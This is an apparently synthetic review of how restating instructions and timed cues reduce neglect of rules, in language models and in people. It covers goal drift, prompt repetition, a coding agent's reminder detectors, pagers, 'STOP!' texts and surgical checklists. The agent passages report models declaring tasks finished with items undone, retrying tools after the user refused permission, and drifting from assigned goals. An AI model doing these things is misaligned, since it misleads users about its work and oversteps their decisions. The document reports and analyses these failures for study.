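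In the main test, three open models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence, averaged over all turns, fell by 6% to 12%. Another AI model rated on a five-point scale how well the responses fitted the customer's goal, character and situation, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. Elsewhere the paper gives divergences less than a tenth as large for two of the models, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

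Evidence on whether reminders lower the settling level is mixed. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

The researchers' test for settling also has a problem. They fitted a line relating each change in divergence to its current value, and took a negative slope as a sign that something pulls the model back. But numbers that vary at random around a fixed average also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number tends to precede a lower one. The 70B model's slopes were −1.05 and −1.01. These slopes are good evidence that drift didn't build up from turn to turn, but they don't show a restoring force. With reminders, the 8B model's slope was −2.44. A slope below −2 means that each correction overshoots by more than the last, so on that estimate the drift would never settle.

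Divergence from GPT-4.1 is also an indirect measure of neglect, since a model can choose different words and still follow the rule. In a second task, the models had to keep writing three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and a personal anecdote. A model that complies with the user is following a newer instruction, which isn't the same as neglecting the old one. The researchers did not compare the reminders with irrelevant messages of equal length.

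### A control for the interruption

The irrelevant sentence at Montana State was a control that separated the effect of the goal from the effect of stopping to speak. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, ran a similar control on language models. They collected 57 long sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied the model's context at various points and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as which programming language the model likes best. In a new chat, a model often answers that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may answer "Python".

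The researchers rated how closely each answer kept to an AI assistant's usual manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models changed by at least 0.3 points compared with a filler conversation of the same length. A scripted exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of them close to the top of the scale. The exchange described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of a bare one-line command.

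This isn't a cure for neglect, because the models had no earlier rule about preferences to follow. The results on output formats are more relevant because the prompt did state a rule there. The scripted exchange raised compliance with four strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no reminder of the assistant's identity worked just as well. The benefit may have come from the interruption, or from an example of a short, obedient reply. A study without such a control could easily credit the benefit to the reminder's content.

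### Repeating a rule after long reasoning

Models that reason before they answer write a lot of text between reading a rule and giving the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 such models on 420 maths problems, each with one to three rules, such as using no commas or writing only in lower case. A program checked whether the answers followed the rules, so the test measured compliance separately from mathematical ability. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all its rules only 51% of the time.

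For three of the models, the researchers added "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and then repeated the rules. Qwen3-32B followed all its rules in 59% of answers, up from 44%, but its maths accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. A much smaller DeepSeek model rose from 17% to 22% on the same measure, while its maths accuracy fell from 32% to 22%. The share of individual rules that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B followed rose by less than one percentage point, and its maths accuracy fell from 52% to 30%, the largest drop of the three. The researchers call the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair only for Qwen3-32B.

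The experiments did not test an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When "Wait" was added on its own to the small DeepSeek model's reasoning, up to eight times, the model followed fewer rules as its reasoning grew longer. Extra thinking time is therefore unlikely to explain the better compliance. It is less clear why the maths got worse. The repeated rules may have distracted the model from the problem, or it may have abandoned correct answers when made to resume reasoning.

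Measurements of attention support the idea that reasoning weakens a rule's influence on a model. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that models usually pay less attention to the words of a rule when they reason first, and that the drop is larger when reasoning leads them to break it. But it found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance, whereas Fu and colleagues found that compliance fell as reasoning grew longer. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of Fu and colleagues' result, since harder problems tend to need longer reasoning and the models also broke more rules on them.

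### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the user's entire prompt lets the model process each part with every other part in context. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models two consecutive copies of each prompt. One task listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Because the question came after the list, the model could use it to process the names only in the second copy. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%.

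When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened it in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would produce only about seven significant differences, with losses as likely as gains. Padding prompts with full stops to the same length as the repeated ones didn't improve performance, so extra length can't explain the benefit. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as the explanation based on order predicts.

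These tests measured general accuracy. A model that picks the wrong name from a list has made an error, but it hasn't necessarily neglected a rule.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering tests. This fits the same explanation if the question follows the passage, because the model then processes the whole passage before it reaches either copy of the question.

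Repetition helped models that reasoned step by step much less. It improved results in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no reliable difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that this kind of reasoning often begins by restating the request, so the model has already repeated it.

### When a task arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting tasks into pieces and revealing at most one per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then gives the number of snowballs he wants and how fast he makes them in later messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when models received the whole task at once.

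The researchers tested two forms of restatement on two models, with tasks in coding, database queries, maths and software tools. The first form added a final message that repeated every piece of the instructions. The second repeated all the earlier pieces each time a new one arrived.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
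| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then a recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Earlier pieces repeated in each message | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The recap recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and repeating the earlier pieces recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap than with all the pieces in a single message. The last message contained every requirement in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. The recap, however, came at the end of a longer conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models guess at missing details, offer complete answers too early and then rely on them. A recap doesn't remove these earlier answers from the context window, so they can still influence the next one.

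The recap's lead over the other method may not come from restatement either, since both methods end with a message that contains all the requirements. The recap also gives the model an extra attempt after it has received every piece. A final message that only asked the model to try again would have isolated the effect of that attempt, but the researchers didn't include one, or a control with irrelevant text of equal length. In practice, software can't time a recap perfectly because the user's last message can't be identified in advance.

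These scores measure whether the final answer was right, so they don't separate neglect from other causes of error. A model can't neglect a requirement it hasn't yet received, and many of the early errors were guesses about information that came later.

### Reciting the evidence and dropping the rest

If earlier text harms performance, removing it may help. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant facts from a long text, then gave them a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. This raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on school maths problems from 36% to 67% when the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about sets of documents.

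Most of Mistral's gain probably came from shortening the prompt. When there were no essays to remove, copying out the facts still raised its accuracy from 71% to 76%, which is a rough estimate of the effect of recitation alone. A better test would have the model recite the facts with the essays still in its context window.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a test would show a smaller benefit. They put the facts right beside the question and added 30,000 blank spaces before them, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Blank spaces and blocked tokens are careful controls for the effect of a long text on a model, but the researchers didn't use filler to test the recitation itself. All these experiments measured general accuracy, mostly on maths, coding and factual questions.

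### Costs and backfires

Repeating a 2,000-token system prompt before each of 50 messages adds 100,000 tokens, as many as the entire long conversation in the toy example. The copies take up space in the context window and give the model more text to process. Doubling an ordinary-length prompt didn't noticeably slow the models that Leviathan and colleagues tested, but doubling very long prompts did slow Anthropic's models. Reminding an agent only when certain events occur during its work uses fewer tokens. Rewriting a to-do list keeps the goal near the end of the context window.

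Emphasising a rule can also make the rest of the answer worse, as the maths scores after repeated rules suggest. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with system prompts. The methods that kept the model closer to its instructions also lowered its score on the knowledge test. Split-softmax lowered the score even though it adds no text, so extra length can't be the only reason.

Sometimes repeated text strengthens the behaviour it should prevent. When an agent's command fails, the error message often includes the command. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that this extra copy roughly doubled the probability that small models would try the same command again. Adding a rule to the system prompt against repeating failed commands made no measurable difference.

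Reasoning models may have less to gain from reminders because they already repeat much of their prompts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured what share of the three-token sequences in a model's reasoning also appeared in its prompt. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share rose from 42% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens to 71% with 64,000. Claude copied less, but its share also rose, from 20% to 30%. The paper treats this copying as a fault and describes a way to train models to copy less.

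### Results on newer models

The experiments on recaps, repeated prompts and repeated rules all used models from 2025 or earlier. Some newer models stray less from their instructions, so reminders have less to fix. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage investments with the goal of maximising profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never did over 30 steps.

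Several of them were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, although the original goal was still in the system prompt. Earlier actions seemed to weaken the instruction's effect, as early answers did in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. A more explicit system prompt helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but made little difference to most of the others. That prompt said explicitly that the goal applied to existing investments as well as new money, so it may have corrected a misunderstanding rather than neglect.

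Newer models also differ widely. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues extended their tests of assistant manner and found almost no change in GPT-6 after long sessions. Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points on the three-point scale, more than any model in their original comparison, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between the two. Newer models had less trouble with strict output formats, and many scored close to the maximum without any reminder.

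## Cues that mark the moment to act

Restating a rule tells someone what to do, but they still have to notice when to do it. A nurse may know that a patient needs a tablet at four o'clock but be deep in conversation then. Reminding her at noon might strengthen her memory of the instruction, but an alarm at four would interrupt the conversation at the right moment, even if it only beeped.

A message such as "give the tablet now" conveys both what to do and when to do it. To test whether the timing matters by itself, researchers have tried cues that carry no information about the task.

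### Remembering what and remembering when

Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention at the right time, which may depend on an event, a clock or one's own activity. *The assessment and rehabilitation of prospective memory problems* (Fish, Wilson and Manly, 2010) gives an example of each: posting a letter on seeing a postbox, phoning the bank at four o'clock and taking medicine after breakfast. The person has to form the intention, retain it while doing other things, retrieve it at the right moment and act. Afterwards they have to remember that they have acted, or they may take the medicine twice.

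*Episodic future thinking together with observational learning benefits prospective memory* separates the "what" component of an intention from the "when". The "what" is the content of the intention, and it depends mainly on memory. The "when" depends on executive functions, the abilities people use to control their own thinking, because people have to watch for the right moment, break off what they are doing and switch to the intended act. According to a theory described in *Recent Reminders with Word-Image Information Can Improve Children’s Prospective Memory Performance*, people set aside attention in advance for this watching. That would explain why they do worse at a task when they expect to act on an intention during it, even if the moment to act never comes.

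Neglect occurs when someone remembers what to do but misses the moment to do it. Fish, Wilson and Manly describe a study in which researchers taught 23 people with Alzheimer's disease to check a wall calendar for a daily task. After a few sessions, 20 of them could say they should check it, but only 15 of those 20 were doing so successfully. Neglect can also occur within seconds of forming an intention, as when someone shutting down a computer thinks "I must take out my memory stick" and then walks off without it.

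The same review found no convincing case of a person with poor prospective memory but otherwise normal memory and attention. Remembering to act therefore seems to rely on abilities that people also use for other things. If only one of those abilities is weak, a remedy may need to support only that one.

### Tones during an office task

In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), Tom Manly and colleagues gave ten people with brain injuries the Hotel test, which consists of five office tasks. Participants had 15 minutes to do some of each task, although finishing all five would have taken more than an hour. To do well, they had to keep track of time and remember to switch tasks. A common error was to become absorbed in one task and leave too little time for the others, or never start them.

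The patients took the test with and without occasional tones, and the researchers had told them to think about what they were doing whenever they heard one. The tones carried no information about the five tasks, so they couldn't help anyone who had forgotten what the tasks were. Without tones, the patients did significantly worse than healthy volunteers of similar age and IQ. With tones, they did significantly better and no longer differed reliably from the volunteers on the important measures.

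Manly and colleagues suggest that this kind of test can help attribute poor performance to neglect rather than to poor memory or misunderstanding. The inference is stronger than any from the spoken goal reminders at Montana State, because those contained the rule. But with only ten patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference between them and healthy volunteers, so the result doesn't mean that the patients did equally well. The comparison was also with silence, and a tone with no agreed meaning might have helped too, just by interrupting a patient's absorption in one task.

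### Text messages that read "STOP!"

Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, tried the same idea in daily life. They trained 20 people with brain injuries to link the word "STOP!" with pausing and reviewing their goals. For ten days, each person had to phone a voicemail service at four set times a day. The researchers taught the task by a method that discourages guessing, so that people would not learn their own mistakes. This made people less likely to miss a call because they had forgotten what to do.

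On five randomly chosen days, the researchers sent each person eight texts that read "STOP!". None arrived within an hour of a call, so the texts could not serve as a signal to pick up the phone. People still made more calls on those days, and closer to the right time. The texts must have had a lasting effect, such as prompting people to review their plans for the day.

People received no texts on the other five days. Any message from the research team, whatever its content, might have reminded people of the team's phone calls, so this experiment doesn't show that people used the texts to review their goals.

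Gracey, Fish and colleagues, in *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*, used irrelevant texts as a control. They randomised 74 people with brain injuries to two groups. One group had two sessions of a shortened form of Goal Management Training, then received eight "STOP" texts at random times each working day for three weeks. The other group had sessions of the same length, with information about brain injury and a computer game, then received eight texts a day that read "AIM research study. Please ignore".

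In the next three-week phase, the control group received the training and the "STOP" texts. The group that had already received them was sent nothing, because any message from the study might by then have prompted them to review their goals. Throughout, participants recorded which of their daily intentions they had carried out. They also had to make three phone calls a day at set times and a fourth at a time of their choice. The researchers could check these calls from answerphone records.

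The researchers analysed the results in several ways. The table gives the advantage of the training and "STOP" texts in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Both phases, people who completed the trial | First phase, people who completed the trial | First phase, everyone randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intentions | 3.7 (0.1 to 7.4) | 1.4 (−5.6 to 8.8) | 1 (−9 to 11) |
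| Phone calls | 7 (2 to 11.8) | 9 (0 to 18) | 5 (−8 to 18) |

On the most favourable estimate for all intentions, someone with 20 intentions a day would carry out about three more every four days. That estimate combines both phases, so it partly compares "STOP" texts with no texts. The first phase was the only one in which both groups received texts, and the overall benefit in that phase was close to zero. Gracey and colleagues point out that the trial was too small for this comparison, and the wide intervals include both a useful benefit and some harm. About a fifth of the participants also dropped out.

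The phone calls showed a clearer benefit, perhaps because answerphone records are a more sensitive measure than people's own diaries, as the researchers suggest. It may also be that a text reminded people of the calls more than of, say, watering the plants, since the texts and calls both involved a phone and the same study. The control texts named the study, so they may have had some of this effect too, which would make the "STOP" texts look less useful than they were.

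Participants received the training and the texts together, so the trial doesn't show whether the texts alone produced the benefit. The advantage was detectable only while people were receiving texts, which suggests that the texts mattered, but the training was also several weeks old by the time the texts stopped. Scores on two tests of executive function, which people took without cues, did not improve. If the combination helped, it probably compensated for the problem rather than curing it.

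Gracey and colleagues also describe an imaging study in which periodic alerts did not improve performance on a test of sustained attention. Activity in part of the right frontal lobe fell while the alerts were in use. The imaging researchers took this to mean that the alerts reduced people's need to keep the goal in mind themselves. The fall could equally mean that people relied on the alerts and made less effort, which would fit the lack of improvement.

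### Whether people stop noticing

People tend to respond less to a signal as it repeats (habituation), so a text might work well for a few days and then lose its effect. Gracey and colleagues allowed for this by excluding data from the first week of each phase, when the texts were still new. Their figures cover the second and third weeks. By the end of the third week, a participant had received about 120 texts.

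So novelty alone can't explain the benefit on the phone task. But the researchers averaged the two remaining weeks, so their figures don't show whether the response was weakening, and the trial had no follow-up after that. Spoken goal reminders became more effective over the first four or five repetitions, but that experiment lasted a single session. Someone who hopes to use cues for years would need to know whether they still work after several months.

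### Pagers that name the task

A content-free cue relies on the person to remember what the task is, while a paging system also supplies the task. The best-studied paging system, NeuroPage, sends reminders, such as to take medicine, to a simple pager at prearranged times. Its largest trial, in 2001, involved 143 people with memory or planning problems. According to Fish, Wilson and Manly, they carried out an average of 30% more of their everyday goals with the pager than before they had it. More than 80% of those who completed the trial improved significantly.

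This gain is much larger than the one in the trial of "STOP" texts, but the two are hard to compare. The paging trial included people with serious memory problems, whereas Gracey and colleagues excluded people whose memory was too poor to retain their intentions. A message that names the task helps people who have forgotten it as well as those who have neglected it. This makes the pager more useful in practice, but its results are weaker evidence about why people failed to act.

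A later trial controlled for the effect of receiving any message at all. For one period, 38 people with multiple sclerosis received NeuroPage reminders, and for another, news headlines or sports updates. They forgot fewer of the tasks in their diaries with the reminders, so the content of a message can matter. Their scores on a questionnaire about everyday memory hardly differed between the two periods, perhaps because completing a few more tasks doesn't change how people see their memory in general.

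For some people in the 2001 trial, the benefit lasted after they gave the pager back, perhaps because the prompted acts had become routine. Others, particularly those with worse executive function, declined once the messages stopped and would probably need a pager permanently.

NeuroPage sent messages whether or not they were still needed. Someone who remembered their medicine unprompted had no way to cancel the reminder. The service also needed time to enter new messages, so it usually couldn't send reminders about plans for the next day or two.

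People can also combine a content-free cue with a written record. Fish, Wilson and Manly describe a patient with profound amnesia who learned to check her diary whenever her watch chimed on the hour. She had to remember only that the chime meant she should check the diary, where her tasks were written.

### If-then plans

Tones, texts and pagers all need a device, but an if-then plan uses something that will happen anyway as the cue. A person who wants to remember to take a tablet might decide, "If I put the kettle on in the morning, then I will take my tablet."

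Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan creates a strong link between a situation and a response, so that the situation triggers the response. Under the proposed mechanism, a person who has named the kettle in advance notices it more readily as a cue, and the link lets them start the act with little further thought. If this is right, an if-then plan makes the review that a content-free cue prompts unnecessary.

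In 2001, Peter Gollwitzer, who introduced the idea of if-then plans, and two colleagues tested how such plans work. Chou recounts in *Implementation Intentions* that people had to respond to a cue while a demanding second task occupied their attention. Those with an if-then plan responded faster than those with only a goal, and their performance on the second task did not suffer. This suggests that the plan did not work by making them think harder about the goal, which should have hurt their performance on the second task.

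Results outside the laboratory vary a good deal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* describes a study of 114 women at a rural English medical practice. The researchers asked some of them to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening appointment. Within three months, 92% of these women had attended, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already highly motivated.

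Callers asked registered Democrats in Pennsylvania about their plans for voting in the 2008 primary. Turnout was 43.8% among people on the call list and 42.9% among those not on it. The callers never reached many of the people on the list, and the estimated effect on those they did reach was 4.1 percentage points. The comparison group got no call, so this estimate includes any effect of the conversation itself as well as any effect of the questions about plans.

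### How large the effect is

Researchers usually report the effect of if-then plans as Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups relative to the spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average with a plan − average without a plan) / standard deviation

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found an effect of 0.65. In *The when and how of planning* (2025), Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found smaller effects for most purposes. The estimates below come from the summaries by The Behavioral Scientist and Chou. The last column gives the share of people without a plan whom the average person with a plan would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If planning had no effect, the share would be 50%.

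| Estimate | *d* | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, all tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2025, all tests | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2025, changes in behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2025, all tests, trim-and-fill correction | 0.35 | 64% |
| 2025, all tests, robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56% |

The two corrections deal with publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Chou reports that Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of it. Trim-and-fill looks for a lopsided scatter of results and adds the studies that seem to be missing. The Bayesian method averages over many statistical models, including some in which significant results are more likely to be published. The two estimates are far apart, and which is closer to the true average depends heavily on why studies are missing. Even the lower estimate shows a small effect, with a 95% interval from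 0.08 to 0.22.

Plans in a true if-then form did better than simple schedules (0.43 against 0.29), and plans that people rehearsed did better than plans they didn't (0.45 against 0.33). These comparisons are between studies, which may differ in other ways too. Rehearsal is a form of restatement, so part of its benefit may come from repeating the goal.

The effect isn't limited to adults. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* combines 42 studies with 12,957 children and reports a small-to-medium effect.

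Most of this evidence relates only loosely to neglect. A person who skips the gym may have forgotten, lacked the time or decided not to go, and counting visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons. *Psychology of Planning* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2025) does list prospective memory and executive functions among the abilities that if-then plans can improve. But an average across hundreds of goals doesn't show how well a plan works for someone who knows a rule, means to follow it and keeps missing the moment to act.

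### A coding agent that stops running tests

Many programmers put an if-then plan such as "After editing code, run the tests" in an agent's system prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how an agent can run the tests after its first few edits but stop doing so after about 20 tool calls, as file contents and command outputs pile up in the context window. The instruction is still there, so if-then wording is not enough to make a model act each time the situation arises.

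Bui built the open-source coding agent OpenDev and saw this kind of failure consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. Agents also declared a job finished with half the to-do list left, or gave up after an error that their instructions told them to retry. Bui blames the distance between the system prompt and the latest messages. That fits the falling share of attention that Li and colleagues measured in Llama 2, but Bui reports no such measurement for OpenDev. Another possible cause is the agent's own record of editing without testing, since models tend to continue a pattern of earlier actions.

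OpenDev's remedy is to have ordinary software watch for the moment when a rule applies. The agent works in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result and chooses again. Between the action and the model's next choice, eight detectors check for signs of trouble:

- a tool has failed and the agent hasn't retried it
- the agent has read files five or more times in a row without doing anything else
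- it is trying again to use a tool after the user refused permission
- it is about to finish with items left on its to-do list
- it is still working although every item is done
- the user has approved a plan and the agent hasn't started on it
- a helper agent has returned results that the main agent hasn't used
- the agent has ended with an empty message

When a detector fires, the software picks a short template, fills in details such as the unfinished items, and adds the message at the end of the context window, immediately before the model's next decision. In Bui's example, an agent with one item outstanding is about to declare that it has finished. The software adds a message naming the item, and the agent completes it.

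This design has an advantage over NeuroPage because the detector checks whether the job is still undone before it sends a reminder. But a detector can check only what software can recognise, and none of the eight conditions matches Bui's opening example of an agent that edits code and skips the tests. That agent would get no reminder unless running the tests was on its to-do list.

OpenDev's messages give specific advice, so they are not content-free. An early version responded to every error with a general instruction to try again. Bui replaced that instruction with advice for six kinds of error. For example, if an edit fails because the file has changed, the new message tells the agent to read the file again before retrying. Bui reports that the change substantially improved recovery. However, the new messages also explained what had gone wrong, so they may have helped with a lack of information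 as much as with neglect.

### Why the reminders have a limit

In early versions of OpenDev, some reminders fired on every pass through the loop, and the agent got stuck responding to the reminder itself. For example, suppose the last item on the list is to upload a file, but the agent has no password for the server. The detector fires because the item is unfinished. The agent replies that it can't upload the file, which leaves the item unfinished, so the detector fires again.

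Bui therefore limited how often these messages can appear. A reminder about unfinished items can appear twice, and advice on recovering from an error three times. Three other messages, such as the one that follows the approval of a plan, can appear only once. If the agent still doesn't comply, the software accepts its decision and continues.

A low limit costs less than it might seem to. If each reminder has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that the agent still hasn't complied after *k* reminders is

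(1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 60%, two reminders leave 16% of failures uncorrected and three leave about 6%. But real reminders aren't independent. An agent that has ignored two identical reminders probably has some reason to ignore the next, so a third would correct fewer failures than the formula predicts.

Another reason Bui gives for the limits is that a model learns to ignore a message it sees on every pass. This would resemble habituation in people, and Wang's experiment with repeated words shows that repetition can weaken an effect in models too. Looping is the opposite problem, where the agent gives the reminder too much weight and neglects the work. Limits guard against both, but choosing the best limit would require knowing which is more common.

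The timing of the counter reset also matters. Bui says in one place that the object holding the counters lasts for a whole session, and in another that it lasts for a single user request. If it lasts for the session, an agent that works all day could use up its two reminders about unfinished items in the first hour.

### Who the message appears to come from

Each message in a conversation has a role, which marks it as coming from the system, the user or the model. OpenDev's reminders come from software but carry the user's role. In early experiments, Bui found that agents complied noticeably more often with these than with reminders in the system role. Bui argues that after 40 turns another system message blends into the background, whereas a message from the user looks like something new that calls for a response.

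The explanation is plausible, since chatbots learn in training to answer whatever the user has just written. But Bui partly attributes the benefit to the message being the most recent, and a system message can be just as recent. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its section on error recovery describes inserting the advice as a system message just before the model's next decision.

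Sending automatic reminders in the user's role may also have a drawback. If the model can't tell whether a message came from the software or the person, it may treat an automatic reminder to finish the list as a new request and override an instruction the person gave, such as leaving the last item until tomorrow.

### What the evidence on models leaves open

Bui says that OpenDev works measurably better with reminders, but the account of the reminders gives no compliance rates comparing reminders with no reminders, or user messages with system messages. The findings are one developer's observations while building a product, and several parts of the software were changing at the same time. They are good evidence that the failures occur and that some reminders stop them, but they don't show how often either happens.

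They also don't separate timing from content. Each OpenDev reminder restates part of the task, arrives at a chosen moment and appears next to the model's decision. An experimenter could separate timing from content by sending one group of agents the full reminder when a detector fires, a second group only "check your instructions" at the same moment, and a third group the full reminder at a random moment. If the short message worked as well as the full one, the cue alone would have been enough.

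Two of the experiments on restating instructions came close to testing a content-free cue, with different results. The short exchange that Ding and colleagues tested helped even without the reminder, but the word "Wait" on its own did not help in Fu and colleagues' study. Manly and colleagues had told their patients to treat the tones as a signal to review their goals, whereas neither of these teams had told the model to treat the added text that way.

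Developers can sometimes automate an action instead of relying on the agent to remember it. OpenDev lets users attach scripts to events, so a program that checks code for errors can run after every edit. A script could run the tests in the same way. This works only for actions that should always follow the event. The model must still decide whether a failed test matters or whether a change needs a new test.

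## Checklists and written task lists

A written list stores the rules outside the person's head, unlike a text message that reads "STOP!". Ticking off items records which steps the person has done, and checking the list before stopping can reveal a missed step.

People use lists either during a task or after it. A cook reads each step of a recipe just before carrying it out, so the recipe can prevent omissions by restating each instruction when it applies. A traveller may pack from memory and then go through a packing list at the door, when the list can only reveal what they left out.

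### A list with one missed item

Suppose a caretaker follows a ten-item checklist when she closes a village hall each night, and item 7 is to lock the back door. One night her phone rings after item 6, and after the call she resumes at item 8.

| How she uses the list | Does she find the unlocked door? |
|---|---|
| Reads each item as she goes, without ticks | No, because nothing on the page shows the gap |
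| Ticks each item as she goes | Yes, if she looks for blank boxes before she leaves |
| Goes through the list at the end and answers from memory | Perhaps not, because she locks the door every night and may be remembering yesterday |
| Goes through the list at the end and tries each door and switch | Yes |

If she had ticked item 7 while reaching for her keys, just before the phone rang, the page would show ten ticks and only trying the door would reveal the mistake. However she used the list, it wouldn't help with a window that isn't on it. A check at the end also comes too late for some steps, such as warning visitors about the icy path before they go home.

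### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist divides its 19 items among three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm aloud the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges. Staff mainly use the list to verify steps they should already have taken, while there is still time to correct an omission.

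*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared surgical patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the major complication rate from 11% to 7%. The researchers also recorded six of the safety steps. Teams carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards, so they still missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

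Much of this improvement probably had little to do with neglect, because some of the steps were new to most of the hospitals. Only two had previously had a policy of confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud, and none had formal team briefings.

Antibiotics are a better example of neglect, because five hospitals already gave them routinely in the operating room. At two of the five, the share of patients who received them at the right time rose, from 57% to 77% at one and from 25% to 51% at the other. But three of the eight hospitals also changed where staff gave antibiotics, to avoid delays on the wards. If these two hospitals were among the three, the new location may have helped as much as the checklist.

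At another hospital, teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the change. The complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .008 by a simple test). Something other than those six steps must have improved, perhaps communication within the team. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the room did not explain the results, but staff knew about the project even when nobody was watching.

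### The same list across Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist was introduced with three months after, at each of 101 hospitals. Most hospitals used a Canadian version of the checklist.

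| Hospitals | Patients before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, all eight | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Haynes and colleagues, four in high-income countries | 1,898 and 1,980 | 0.9% → 0.6% | 10.3% → 7.1% |
| Ontario, 101 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a reduction close to the halving in the first study but not a smaller, useful benefit.

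The two studies' results on deaths are closer than their headline figures suggest. In the first study, deaths fell most at the hospitals in poorer countries, and the fall at the four in high-income countries, like the fall in Ontario, was not statistically significant. The difference in complications is harder to explain. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which are less accurate than following each patient. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day cases, compared with around 10% in the first study, so there were fewer complications to prevent.

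### Whether teams used the list or only ticked it

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist that cites an editorial by the Harvard researcher Lucian Leape, questions such self-reported figures.

Studies elsewhere give reason to doubt that hospital staff use checklists consistently and complete them. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the mandatory form in the patient's notes for 93% of gynaecological operations, but staff had marked every item on only 22% of the forms. In Colorado, hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that its use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) then sent observers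 to ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

Checklist use can also decline over time. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports completed or partly completed checklists for 89% of operations in May 2012, soon after staff training, and for 18% in November.

Teams are particularly likely to miss the final pause. The gynaecology study cites Australian research in which teams used the list at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. It suggests that staff are unsure when to do the last check because no particular event marks the moment. Even with a written list, people still need a cue to look at it.

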